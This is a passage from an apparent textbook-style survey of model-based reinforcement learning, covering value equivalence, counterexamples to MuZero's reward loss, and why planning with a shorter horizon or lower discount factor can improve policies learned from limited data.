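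The set of candidate value functions determines how strict the loss is. If it contains every function between 0 and 1, the loss equals the total variation. If it contains only Lipschitz functions, the loss is equivalent to the Wasserstein distance, as Asadi and colleagues showed in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). With a smaller set, the loss penalizes fewer errors, but the guarantee covers fewer value functions.

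Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea as value equivalence in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if, for every policy and function in those sets, both models give the same immediate reward plus discounted expected next value. With 100 states and 4 actions, a full transition model has 39,600 free parameters. Ten value functions impose at most 4,000 equations on them, which leaves many different models that are equally good for those functions. Adding policies and functions narrows the choice until only the true model remains.

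Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can select a model that is not value equivalent to the environment, even when the restricted class of models contains one that is exactly value equivalent. In their experiments, an agent collected data with random actions in two small grid-like games and a pole-balancing task, then planned in models of limited capacity. Value-equivalent models generally led to better policies than maximum-likelihood ones, especially when capacity was low. This approach requires someone to choose the relevant policies and functions before the agent knows the best policy.

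### Two counterexamples to the MuZero loss

Grimm and colleagues count MuZero among the applications of value equivalence. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning in a latent model. Jiang studies a simplified version of its loss. In this version, training starts from a logged state, replays the logged actions in the model, and compares the predicted rewards, but not the predicted states, with the logged ones. MuZero's full loss also has terms for values and policies, as the code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, so the counterexamples strictly apply only to the reward part. Jiang expects the broad conclusions to hold under small changes to the loss.

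His first counterexample has two steps. The first action makes no difference and gives no reward. The agent then enters state A, B or C, where the second action has the following rewards.

| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

In the true environment, A and C each occur half the time and B never does. A wrong model always predicts B. The log comes from an agent that acted at random.

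Suppose the logged second action was left. The real reward was 1 or 0 with equal probability. The true model samples its own state, independently of what happened in the log, so it also predicts 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its prediction is wrong half of the time, so its expected squared error is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 1/2, so its squared error is always 1/4. The same calculation holds if the action was right. Minimizing this loss therefore selects the wrong model, even with unlimited data.

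Predicting the mean reward instead of a sampled one removes this preference but does not identify the right model. The true model then also predicts 1/2, so both models have a loss of 1/4. They tie because the replay fixes the actions in advance. A real agent can look at the state and choose left in A and right in C, which earns 1 every time, but the wrong model values this policy at only 1/2. If the agent could instead take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 at the start, a planner using the wrong model would take it and earn 0.4 less than it could.

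Under the random policy, A, B and C are all worth 1/2, so the two models are value equivalent for that policy. They are not value equivalent for the best policy, under which A and C are worth 1.

The second counterexample is deterministic. The true environment is a chain of H steps in which the agent's actions don't affect the next state. Only the last action affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The wrong model is a branching tree whose states record every past action. Its rewards are the same, except that it predicts 100 if the agent chooses right at every step.

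An agent that acts at random goes right at all H steps with probability 2^−H. For 20 steps this is about one in a million, so a log of 10,000 trajectories has roughly a 1% chance of containing the only sequence that exposes the error. Without that sequence in the log, the two models have identical losses, yet under the wrong one the policy of always going right has a value of 100, when its true value is 0.

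The log covers this policy well by the usual measure. The policy always goes right and the random agent goes right half of the time, so the coverage ratio is only 2 at every state-action pair the policy visits. Maximum likelihood would quickly reject the wrong model, because after an early move right the tree predicts a different next state from the one in the log. The reward loss doesn't use next states, so it requires coverage of whole action sequences, which can become exponentially harder to get as the horizon grows.

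Jiang grants that one could reasonably blame the definition of coverage, since the log hardly covers the tree's many states. The example would no longer work if coverage were measured by where the policy goes in the model. He replies that maximum likelihood works under the weaker condition, and that a latent model can contain the same tree in its own memory even when the log covers every real state. He also cites Tian and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a reward-prediction loss may be justified in linear control with Gaussian noise.

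### Correcting value-based losses

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a family of losses that includes MuZero's value loss and a version of the value-aware loss that uses the current value estimate. It calls a loss uncalibrated if minimising it can lead to a wrong answer even when a correct one is available. Both losses are uncalibrated when the model samples its predictions, because they include the variance of those samples and therefore favour models that are too certain.

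Jiang's first counterexample has the same fault. The true model has a loss of 1/2, of which 1/4 comes from the randomness of the environment and 1/4 from the model's own sampling. Voelcker and colleagues estimate the sampling part from repeated samples and subtract it. This is easier than correcting the bisimulation loss, because the agent can sample its own model as often as needed.

In the counterexample, the subtraction produces the same tie as predicting mean rewards. To break the tie, the loss has to compare values that reflect a better policy. Under the best policy, A and C are worth 1 and B is worth 1/2, so a value-aware loss is 0 for the true model and 1/4 for the wrong one.

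Even with a perfect model, MuZero can also learn the wrong values, because it trains its value estimates with the same loss and may compare a simulated A with a logged C. If the policy always goes left, A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but this training pulls both estimates towards 1/2. The variance correction cannot fix this, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with an ordinary value-learning loss.

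Their analysis also partly supports the use of deterministic models. If the environment and the value function are continuous, a deterministic latent model exists that predicts the expected next value exactly, even when transitions are random. In Jiang's example, a model that always leads to A gives the right value for the best policy, although it is wrong about the state half the time. For the policy of always going left, it predicts 1 instead of 1/2. The result applies to one value function at a time, and it doesn't show that training will find such a model.

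In tests on 1,000 small random MDPs, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value error except when transitions were nearly deterministic. In tests on simulated robots, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training on the humanoid but made less difference on the dog. Probabilistic models did better on the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic, while a deterministic model with a value-aware loss did best on the humanoid.

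### Does one-step accuracy predict planning success?

Researchers still commonly compare latent models by their one-step prediction error. LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) is a test case for this practice. It learns from images and actions without rewards, and predicts the next latent state deterministically under a squared-distance loss. With that loss alone, the encoder could map every image to the same point and predict perfectly. An extra loss term prevents this by keeping the latent states spread out in a roughly Gaussian distribution.

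To plan, the agent samples many action sequences, keeps those whose predicted final latent state is closest to the latent state of a goal image, and then samples again near them. In TwoRoom, a simple task in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door, Maes and colleagues reported that the agent succeeded in about 87% of episodes, less often than the methods they compared it with.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt the method independently and tested three sets of trained weights on the same episodes: the released version, his early attempt, which supplied actions and images in the wrong format, and his corrected version. He measured one-step error relative to predicting that nothing moves. The goals were images from 25 or 100 frames later in a recorded episode, and every success rate is out of 50 episodes.

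| Model | One-step error | 25 frames, 50 steps allowed | 100 frames, 50 steps allowed | 100 frames, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Success rose with accuracy for nearby goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best for distant ones. With 50 steps allowed, planning with either of the two more accurate models ended farther from the goal on average than taking random actions, because it tended to overshoot. The most accurate model came second of the three for distant goals, not last as Singh writes, although its lead over the released version was too small to be statistically reliable (p = 0.29). Choosing a model by one-step accuracy would still have meant a success rate of 26% instead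 of 80% for these goals.

The experiment cannot show that accuracy caused the failures. Each model came from a single training run, and the early version used one past frame as context while the other two used three. The distant goals were also unusual, because only episodes that ran to the time limit were long enough to supply them, and the data-collecting policy had reached its own target in just 1.5% of those episodes. Singh suggests that accurate models may lead the planner to choose extreme actions, but did not test this.

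In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) ran a more controlled study of LeWorldModel. They continued training the released models on three tasks, with three runs per task, and measured one-step error in physical units. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, the first extra pass through the data cut the error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94.4%. Over the next four passes, the error kept falling in every run, but success stayed flat. Across the fifteen models from all five passes, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

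A ceiling on success does not seem to explain the lack of improvement. When the block started in a region with few training examples, success began at only 80% and still did not improve after the first pass. On TwoRoom, error fell by 93% while success fell by 0.7 percentage points, well within the noise. However, the fifteen PushT models differ in error by only about 15%, and tests of this size cannot detect gains smaller than about 4 to 7 points. The study is good evidence against choosing between similar models by small differences in one-step error, but it doesn't show that large differences are irrelevant.

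The theory is consistent with these results. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026), which covers models of this type, bounds the planning loss over T steps by a constant times T times the square root of the latent prediction error. Halving the error therefore lowers the bound by only 29%. The bound also uses the error for the worst action, whereas training measures the error on logged actions. Because it is only an upper bound, it cannot be used to predict which of two models will lead to better plans.

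Planning success is also an imperfect test of a model, because it depends on the planner too. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) kept three other latent models fixed and changed only how the planner sampled actions. The models took actions in blocks of five, but the original planner sampled all five independently, so they tended to cancel out. The new planner chose one action and held it for the whole block. With the same models, goals and amount of computation, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable without a better model.

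Singh's planner already held its actions for a whole block, so this fault cannot explain his results, although another weakness in the search could. On one of Yin and colleagues' navigation tasks, the new planner removed 11 of one model's 13 failures, while keeping the old planner and switching to a newer predictor removed only 2.

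## Why planning less far ahead can give a better policy

Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that planning less far ahead can improve a policy when the model comes from limited data, though it cannot when the model is exact. They explain this as a form of overfitting. A planner with a long horizon has more policies to choose from, and with little data it may pick one that looks best only because of chance errors in the model.

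The stay-or-quit game shows how planning less far ahead can help or hurt. Even if the game were certain to continue, always staying would be worth 4/(1−γ), which exceeds the $9 for quitting only if γ is above 5/9. A player who plans with γ = 0.5 therefore quits whatever the log contains.

Suppose the true chance of continuing is 0.4 instead of 2/3. Judged at 0.9, staying is then worth $6.25, so quitting is right. A player who also plans at 0.9 will wrongly stay if the game continued after at least five of the seven logged stays. This happens with about 10% of logs and costs $2.75 each time, for an average loss of $0.26. A player who plans at 0.5 quits whatever the log shows, and so loses nothing. In the original game, where staying is right, the player who plans at 0.9 wrongly quits with 43% of logs, for an average loss of $0.43, while the player who plans at 0.5 always loses $1. The shorter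 horizon keeps noise in the log from affecting the choice, but it also keeps the player from using the log to learn when staying is better.

### How the horizon limits the choice of policies

Jiang and colleagues made the idea precise by counting policies. They fixed the states, the actions and the reward for each state-action pair, but allowed any transition probabilities. For each planning discount factor γ, they considered the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities. They proved that any policy in the set for one discount factor is also in the set for every larger one.

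When γ is 0, the set contains a single policy, provided that each state has one action with the highest immediate reward. If the best immediate reward differs between at least two states, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies when γ is close enough to 1, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, the set grows from 1 policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible ones.

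The proof of nesting works by slowing the environment down. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ under transition probabilities T, and let γ′ be a larger discount factor. In a new environment, the agent stays where it is with probability α at each step and otherwise moves according to T. The Bellman equation for any policy's value V′ in the new environment is

V′ = R + γ′(1−α)TV′ + γ′αV′,

where R and T now hold the rewards and transitions under that policy. Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1−γ′α gives

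V′ = R/(1−γ′α) + [γ′(1−α)/(1−γ′α)] TV′.

This is the Bellman equation of the old environment with every reward multiplied by the same constant and the expression in square brackets as the discount factor. Setting α to (1−γ/γ′)/(1−γ) makes that expression equal to γ. Every policy's value at γ′ in the new environment is therefore a fixed multiple of its value at γ in the old one, so the same policy is optimal in both. For example, to raise the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9, the agent has to stay put with probability 8/9, and all values become five times as large.

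The theorem requires the rewards to be fixed. If they could vary too, rewarding exactly the actions that a policy takes would make that policy optimal at any discount factor, so the set would always contain every policy. The counting argument therefore applies to an agent that knows the rewards and estimates only the transitions.

Nesting also describes all possible environments taken together. In a single environment, the best action can change and then change back as γ rises, as *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates with a fork in a path. Suppose that going left gives a reward of 8 now and 25 two steps later, while going right gives a reward of 30 one step later. Left is better when γ is below 0.4 or above 0.8, and right is better in between. If the evaluation discount factor is 0.9, a planner that uses 0.2 correctly goes left, while one that uses 0.6 mistakenly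 goes right. Moving the planning discount factor closer to the evaluation discount factor can therefore lead to a worse choice, even with a perfect model.

### A bound on the planning loss

The count enters a bound on the planning loss. Suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and Rmax, and the agent has n samples of the next state for every state-action pair. Write γeval for the evaluation discount factor. Then with probability at least 1−δ,

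planning loss ≤ (γeval−γ)Rmax/((1−γeval)(1−γ)) + (2Rmax/(1−γ)²) × √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n)).

The first term comes from looking less far ahead. It equals Rmax/(1−γeval) − Rmax/(1−γ), the most that a policy's value can change when γ replaces γeval. More data do not reduce it, and it is zero only when the two discount factors are equal.

The second term bounds the loss from planning in an estimated model. As with the simulation lemma, the loss is at most twice the largest value error, and the value error is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest one-step error. For a fixed policy, the one-step error is the difference between an average over n samples and its expectation. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this difference with high probability. The bound is proportional to the range of the values, which gives the other factor of 1/(1−γ). But the planner's choice of policy depends on the data, so the bound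 has to hold for every policy it might choose, at every state-action pair, which is why |S||A||Π| appears inside the logarithm.

A small example shows how much the bound can guarantee. It has 10 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1, a γeval of 0.99, 1,000 samples per state-action pair and a δ of 0.05. No policy can lose more than 100. The values of the bound below all use the maximum number of policies, 1,024.

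| Planning γ | First term | Second term | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.2 | 99.2 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.7 | 98.7 |
| 0.67 | 97 | 1.5 | 98.5 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 16.5 | 106.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1,650 | 1,650 |

The bound is lowest at a planning discount factor near 0.67, but even there it rules out almost nothing, and at 0.9 it is vacuous. It does suggest that the planning horizon should grow with the amount of data. If |Π| is held at 1,024, the effective horizon that minimizes the bound is proportional to √n, so quadrupling the data doubles it. The full horizon gives the lowest bound only above about 1.1 million samples per state-action pair, and at that point the bound is still 50.

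The number of policies also matters less than the overfitting explanation implies. Replacing 1,024 policies with a single one would shrink the second term by only 30%, because the number is inside a logarithm and a square root. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 shrinks the term by 96% through the factor 1/(1−γ)² alone. In this small problem, a short horizon lowers the bound mainly because there is less future value to misestimate and errors have fewer steps in which to add up. The number of policies matters more in large problems, where its logarithm can grow in proportion to the number of states.

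In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) call the bound loose because it ignores the structure of the problem, such as how much actions influence the next state.

Jiang and colleagues proved a second version for agents that must also estimate the rewards. It replaces the count with Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the policies' values can fit noise. For each policy and sample, the calculation adds the observed reward to γ times the policy's true value at the observed next state. It then gives each sample a random plus or minus sign and finds the policy with the largest signed average of these sums. The complexity is the mean of this largest average over many random draws of the signs. If it is large, then for almost any random pattern of signs, some policy's sums will fit it.

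No one has proved that this complexity always rises with γ, but it rose steadily in the 10,000 random MDPs in which Jiang and colleagues measured it. The second version of the bound is still no more useful as a guarantee, because in the problem above with γ at 0.5, the parts that do not involve the complexity already add up to about 99.5.

### Random MDPs and tree search

The experiments in the 2015 paper are better evidence than the bound. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states, 2 actions and a γeval of 0.99. Each action could lead to five of the ten states with random probabilities, and the mean rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. For each MDP they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories. A trajectory had ten steps of random actions, so a state-action pair had 2.5 to 25 samples on average, depending on the dataset size.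 They estimated a model from each dataset and planned in it with eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99.

In the MDP whose results are plotted, the planning loss was U-shaped in γ, and the γ with the lowest loss rose as the data increased. Averaged over all MDPs, the best γ also rose with the amount of data, but it stayed between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99. The correlation between the amount of data and the best γ was positive in nearly every individual MDP.

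A separate run with known rewards shows the overfitting more directly. As γ increased, the planned policy's value in the estimated model kept rising, while its value in the true environment rose and then fell.

The bound would have been a poor guide to choosing γ here. With 25 samples per state-action pair, it is lowest at γ = 0, which means ignoring the future. The random MDPs also favour short horizons, because every action can lead at random to as many as half of the states, so few choices have lasting consequences.

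A further experiment used RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover has to find out which rocks are worth collecting. The planner had an accurate simulator, but the problem is far too large to solve exactly, so it used UCT, which builds a search tree from many trajectories simulated from the current situation. The number of trajectories took the place of the amount of data, and the maximum search depth took the place of γ. An intermediate depth earned the most reward with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 trajectories, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. Sampling noise can therefore make a shorter horizon better even when the simulator is accurate.

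### Choosing the discount factor by cross-validation

An agent cannot plot the U-shaped curve for its own problem, because that requires the true environment. Jiang and colleagues tried three-fold cross-validation instead. They split the logged transitions at random into three parts, estimated a model from two of them and planned in it with each candidate γ. They then estimated a second model from the remaining part and used it to calculate each policy's value at γeval. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and chose the γ with the highest average value.

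On 10,000 random MDPs, low fixed values of γ did relatively badly with large datasets, as did high values with small datasets. Choosing γ by cross-validation did nearly as well as the best fixed value at every dataset size.

Its scores are biased, though, whereas in supervised learning the average error on held-out data is usually an unbiased estimate of the true error. A policy's value depends nonlinearly on the transition probabilities, so even unbiased estimates of those probabilities give biased estimates of the value. Suppose the held-out part of a log from the original game contains three stays. Always staying is truly worth $10, but its estimated value is $4, $5.71, $10 or $40, depending on whether the game continued after none, one, two or all three. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average $17.71. Jiang and colleagues warn that the bias can also make short-sighted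 policies look better than they are, because a small sample contains less randomness than the environment.

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, raise the more practical objection that a lower discount factor helps most when there are few transitions per state-action pair, which is also when there are too few to split. The 2015 result shows that splitting can work even then, but it covers only random MDPs with ten states.

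### Errors that more data do not remove

The theory so far concerns estimation error, so the advantage of a short horizon should shrink as data accumulate. But approximation error can also make a short horizon better.

Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, had already found an example in Tetris. The score counts every cleared line equally, whenever it comes, so the natural discount factor γ for evaluating a policy is 1. They computed policies with approximate value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation but stores only an approximation of the resulting values. The policies cleared about 4,000 lines per game on average when computed with γ = 1, and slightly more than 20,000 when computed with γ between 0.84 and 0.88.

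One explanation comes from the standard error bounds. If each fit has an error of ε, as a share of the largest possible value, the loss is at most the first term of the 2015 bound plus 2γεRmax/(1−γ)³. For a γeval of 0.9 and an ε of 1%, this sum is lowest when γ is about 0.77.

Petrik and Scherrer doubted this explanation because the cubic factor greatly exaggerates the loss when γ is close to 1. The true loss cannot grow faster than the largest possible value, which is proportional to 1/(1−γ). They proposed another explanation, that rewards arrive less often than errors. A Tetris player needs 2.5 pieces on average to clear a line, whereas fitting errors enter at every step. Lowering γ should then reduce the accumulated error by more than it reduces the rewards that the planner takes into account. But with γeval = 0.99, their bound predicts an improvement only when the approximation error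 is at least 0.4/(1−γeval), which is very large, so this explanation only partly accounts for the clear fivefold gain in Tetris.

Planning less far ahead also introduces an error that more data cannot remove. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a chain of states where the learner counts only the next H rewards and a reward of size M lies beyond them. The learner picks a policy that is best over H steps, and that policy's true loss grows without limit as M increases. The first term of the 2015 bound covers such cases because it is proportional to the largest reward. A designer who suspects that a rare, distant outcome outweighs everything else has little reason to shorten the horizon, however noisy the model is.

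### Discounting as regularisation

In statistics, regularisation means pulling an estimate towards something simpler so that it follows noise less closely. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how a lower discount factor γ regularises temporal-difference learning. This model-free method moves the value estimate V(s) of a state s towards the observed reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state.

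They proved that learning with γ gives exactly the same sequence of estimates as learning with γeval if the latter multiplies the rewards by γeval/γ, multiplies the step size by γ/γeval, and adds a penalty of λV(s)² to the loss, where λ = (γeval−γ)/(2γ). For example, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to λ = 0.05. The penalty pulls all estimates towards zero, so an estimate that is high by chance does less damage.

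Amit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems on a four-by-four grid, estimating the value of a fixed policy at a γeval of 0.99. With small datasets, learning with a lower discount factor gave clearly more accurate values. Because the policy was fixed, a smaller set of candidate policies cannot explain the improvement. L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, helped about as much.

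In simulated robot tasks, a γ of about 0.99 worked well with 200,000 steps of experience, the largest amount tried, and lower values were generally better with less experience. Results varied so much between tasks that Amit and colleagues recommend searching for the best γ for each task and amount of data.

One weakness of the penalty is that it applies to states in proportion to how often they appear in the data, so a state that never appears gets no regularisation. In the grid problems, a lower discount factor helped less when the data were spread unevenly, but L2 regularisation also helped less, so the weighting may not be the cause.

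Rathnam and colleagues turned this weakness into a general objection for model-based planning. They proved that planning at (1−ε)γeval gives the same optimal policy as planning at γeval with an altered model. The altered model gives a weight of 1−ε to each estimated next-state distribution and ε to a fixed distribution, which is the same for every state and action. The fixed part adds the same amount to the value of every action in every state, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The rest is the original model with future values multiplied by 1−ε.

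The alteration resembles a Bayesian prior, which in effect adds imaginary observations to the real ones. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 makes ε equal to 4/9, which corresponds to 0.8 imaginary observations for each real one. A state-action pair with 10 real observations gets 8 imaginary ones, and a pair with 1,000 gets 800. An ordinary prior would add the same number to both pairs. If it added 8, its weight would be 44% for the first pair and 0.8% for the second. Rathnam and colleagues therefore describe a lower discount factor as regularising well-sampled pairs more strongly. It is perhaps clearer to say that it gives the imaginary observations the same weight, here 44%, for every pair, however many real observations the pair has.

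They compared the two methods on the random MDPs from 2015 and on two other small problems. With equal numbers of observations for every state-action pair, the methods had identical planning losses, as the theorem requires. When they drew the pairs at random, so that the numbers differed slightly, an ordinary prior led to lower losses in all three problems over a range of strengths. Knowledge of the environment also helped. In River Swim, where an agent swims against a current towards a large reward, a prior in which one action always leads left and the other always leads right did better than the methods that pull every action towards the same distribution.

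They also derived a separate prior weight for each pair, intended to minimise the squared error of its estimated transition probabilities. The weight is K/(K+N), where N is the number of real observations and K depends on the true probabilities. For staying in the original game, K is 8, so with seven observations the weight should be 0.53. But the player doesn't know the true probabilities, and using the estimates 4/7 and 3/7 instead gives a K of 48 and a weight of 0.87. Despite this sensitivity, the method matched or nearly matched the best single setting in their simulations, without any tuning.

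The equivalence is proved, but how much the uneven treatment matters in practice is less certain. An earlier study, *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021), found the effect of uneven data inconclusive. In the most realistic 2023 test, a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, a lower discount factor and an ordinary prior performed similarly. The follow-up, *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024), extends the equivalence to model-free learning, but in that setting its pair-by-pair weights did worse than a single weight for all pairs.

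### Recent tests in larger problems

A short horizon can also work better when the agent lacks information. Lefebvre and Durand used a model-free algorithm to train agents to balance a pole on a cart, with ten agents for each combination of five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, agents with a discount factor of 0.98 earned the most reward. With moderate noise, some lower discount factors did better, and with heavy noise no discount factor worked.

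They also took 10,000 random MDPs and hid increasing amounts of the state from the agent. For each version they computed the discount factor above which the optimal policy no longer changes, and this threshold tended to fall as the agent saw less. An agent that cannot distinguish any states loses nothing by planning with γ = 0. This part of the study did not estimate anything from data, so estimation error cannot explain the result. The shorter horizon was sufficient because the agent could no longer act on the details that a longer one would take into account.

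Other tasks need a long horizon. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a model-free agent learned to adjust an evolutionary algorithm's settings while the algorithm ran. For larger problems, raising the discount factor consistently improved results in some tests, but it also made learning less stable. With a different reward definition, the usual discount factor of 0.99 worked best.

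*HaM-World* (2026) comes closer to the original question because it plans in a learned model. The test kept the trained models fixed and varied only how many steps the planner looked ahead, normally six. Performance was best at between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, it was better than at six on one task but 8.8% to 85.8% worse on the other three.

Jiang and colleagues would predict this pattern, but model errors may not be the only cause. The planner tried the same number of action sequences at every horizon. There are far more possible sequences of 20 actions than of 6, so it searched the longer ones less thoroughly. Repeating the test with a larger search budget, or with the true simulator in place of the model, would help separate the two causes.

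## Problems in which a short planning horizon costs little

The 2015 bound gives the same maximum loss from a short planning horizon for every problem. With rewards up to 1 and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, planning with a discount factor of 0.9 could lose as much as 90 out of a maximum value of 100, even with an exact model. In many problems the loss is smaller. A website that recommends an article to each visitor loses nothing by ignoring the future if its choice has no effect on who visits next. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of this kind that limit the loss when the model is exact. Some of these features depend only on the rewards, some only on the transitions, and some on both.

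### Value variation and action variation

Value variation, κ, is the largest difference in optimal value between any two states, computed with the planning discount factor γ. Suppose a worker moves between rooms. In every room one lever pays $1 and the others pay nothing, and the lever pulled determines the next room. Every room has the same optimal value, so κ is 0 and the worker can simply pull the paying lever each time. The largest possible κ is Rmax/(1−γ), which occurs when one room gives the maximum reward, Rmax, at every step and another always gives nothing.

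κ is small when bad situations are easy to leave. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can get from any state to the best one in d steps on average, κ is at most d, because the agent loses at most those d steps of reward.

Action variation, δ, is the largest L1 distance between the next-state distributions of two actions in the same state. For the website it is 0, and planning with γ = 0 is then optimal. It reaches its maximum of 2 when two actions lead to entirely different states, as often happens in deterministic problems. In the stay-or-quit game, the game continues with probability 2/3 after staying and never after quitting, so δ is 4/3. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) points out that a low δ also makes exploration easier, because when all actions lead to similar states, an agent that acts at random explores about as well as one with a clever strategy.

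### The Blackwell discount factor

With the exact probabilities, a player of the stay-or-quit game should quit if γ is below 5/6 and stay if it is above, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 does not change the optimal policy. The Blackwell discount factor, γB, is the value of γ above which the optimal policy stops changing. In this game it is 5/6.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell discount factor, a threshold below 1 above which the set of optimal policies no longer changes. Under a fixed policy, the value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. The values of two policies at that state are therefore either equal for every γ or equal at only finitely many values of γ, so the last crossing is below 1. The best action can change several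 times before then. They construct a problem with six states and two actions in which it changes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

γB can also be extremely close to 1. An example from Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, amounts to the following gamble. An agent can do nothing, or pay $3 to start a run of coin flips that ends at the first tails. Nine heads in a row earn it $1 per step forever. The gamble is worthwhile only if the effective horizon is longer than about 1,545 steps, and each further flip roughly doubles that number. The problem has just ten states.

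### The structural bound and its proof

With an exact model, the loss from planning at γ instead of γB, judged at γB, is at most

(δ/2)κ(γB−γ) / ((1−γB)(1−γB(1−δ/2))).

Lefebvre and Durand reproduce the main steps of the proof, which starts by splitting a policy's long-horizon value into short-horizon values. The value at γB equals the value at γ plus (γB−γ) times the sum, over all later steps k, of γB^(k−1) times the expected short-horizon value of the state reached at step k. For a constant reward of 1, with γ = 0.9 and γB = 0.99, this gives 10 + 0.09 × 100 × 10 = 100, which matches the long-horizon value calculated directly as 1/(1 − 0.99).

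The short-sighted policy does at least as well on the first part as the policy that is best at γB, because it maximises that part. It can do worse overall only by leading to worse states later. After k steps, the two policies' state distributions share at least (1−δ/2)^k of their probability, by the overlap argument that Lobel and Parr applied to a model and its environment. States in the remainder can differ in value by at most κ. Summing these differences over all steps gives the bound.

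For δ = 0.2, κ = 1, γB = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 8.3, compared with 90 for the bound that ignores structure.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from κ, which is a tenth of its largest possible value. With κ still at 1, raising δ from 0.2 to its maximum of 2 would increase the bound only from 8.3 to 9. If the two policies can diverge by 10% at every step, they may have almost nothing in common well before a hundred steps. The bound drops to 4.5 when δ is 0.02 and to 0.8 when δ is 0.002. Action variation therefore lowers the bound much only when δ/2 is at most about 1−γB, which is hard to satisfy when the horizon is long.

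The proof also works if γB is replaced by any other evaluation discount factor above γ. Another factor is usually preferable, because evaluating policies at γB can hide a loss. The last two policies to change rank have the same value at γB. In the game, staying and quitting are both worth $9 at 5/6, so the player who plans at 0.5 and quits loses nothing when evaluated at 5/6, but loses $1 when evaluated at 0.9. The structural bound on that $1 loss is $34, and the bound without structure is $72.

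### Adding model error

Lefebvre and Durand extended the bound to planning in an estimated model. They split the planning loss into a bias, which is the loss from using the shorter horizon with an exact model, and a variance, which is the further loss from using the estimated model at that horizon.

They also replace δ with two narrower quantities, δ₁ for the bias and δ₂ for the variance. For δ₁, they compare next-state distributions only in states where the short-sighted policy and the policy for γB choose different actions. δ₁ is 0 once γ exceeds γB, whereas δ doesn't depend on γ. For δ₂, they compare only states where the estimated model leads to a different action from the exact one, so δ₂ falls to 0 as the data grow.

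Write g(δ) for (δ/2)/(1−γB(1−δ/2)), which rises from 0 to 1 as δ goes from 0 to 2. Write ε for the loss caused by the estimated model when the policy is judged at the planning discount factor γ. Their bound is then

planning loss ≤ κ(γB−γ)/(1−γB) × (g(δ₁) + g(δ₂)) + ε(1−γ)/(1−γB).

If δ₁ and δ₂ are both 0.2, ε is 0.5 and the other numbers are as before, the bound is 16.5 + 5, or 21.5. The bound from the 2015 argument is 90 + 0.5, or 90.5.

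The new bound is tighter when ε is at most Rmax/(1−γ) − κ(g(δ₁) + g(δ₂)). In the example this limit is about 8.2 and ε cannot exceed 10, so the condition is easy to meet. The condition fails when κ is near its maximum and both action variations are near 2, because the new bound then counts almost the whole structural loss twice. In random MDPs with between 1 and 50 samples per state-action pair, Lefebvre and Durand found that the condition held in roughly 80% to 100% of cases, depending on γ and the amount of data. The bound used for comparison was often close to vacuous, so this result doesn't establish that the new bound is tight.

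### When the agent sees only part of the state

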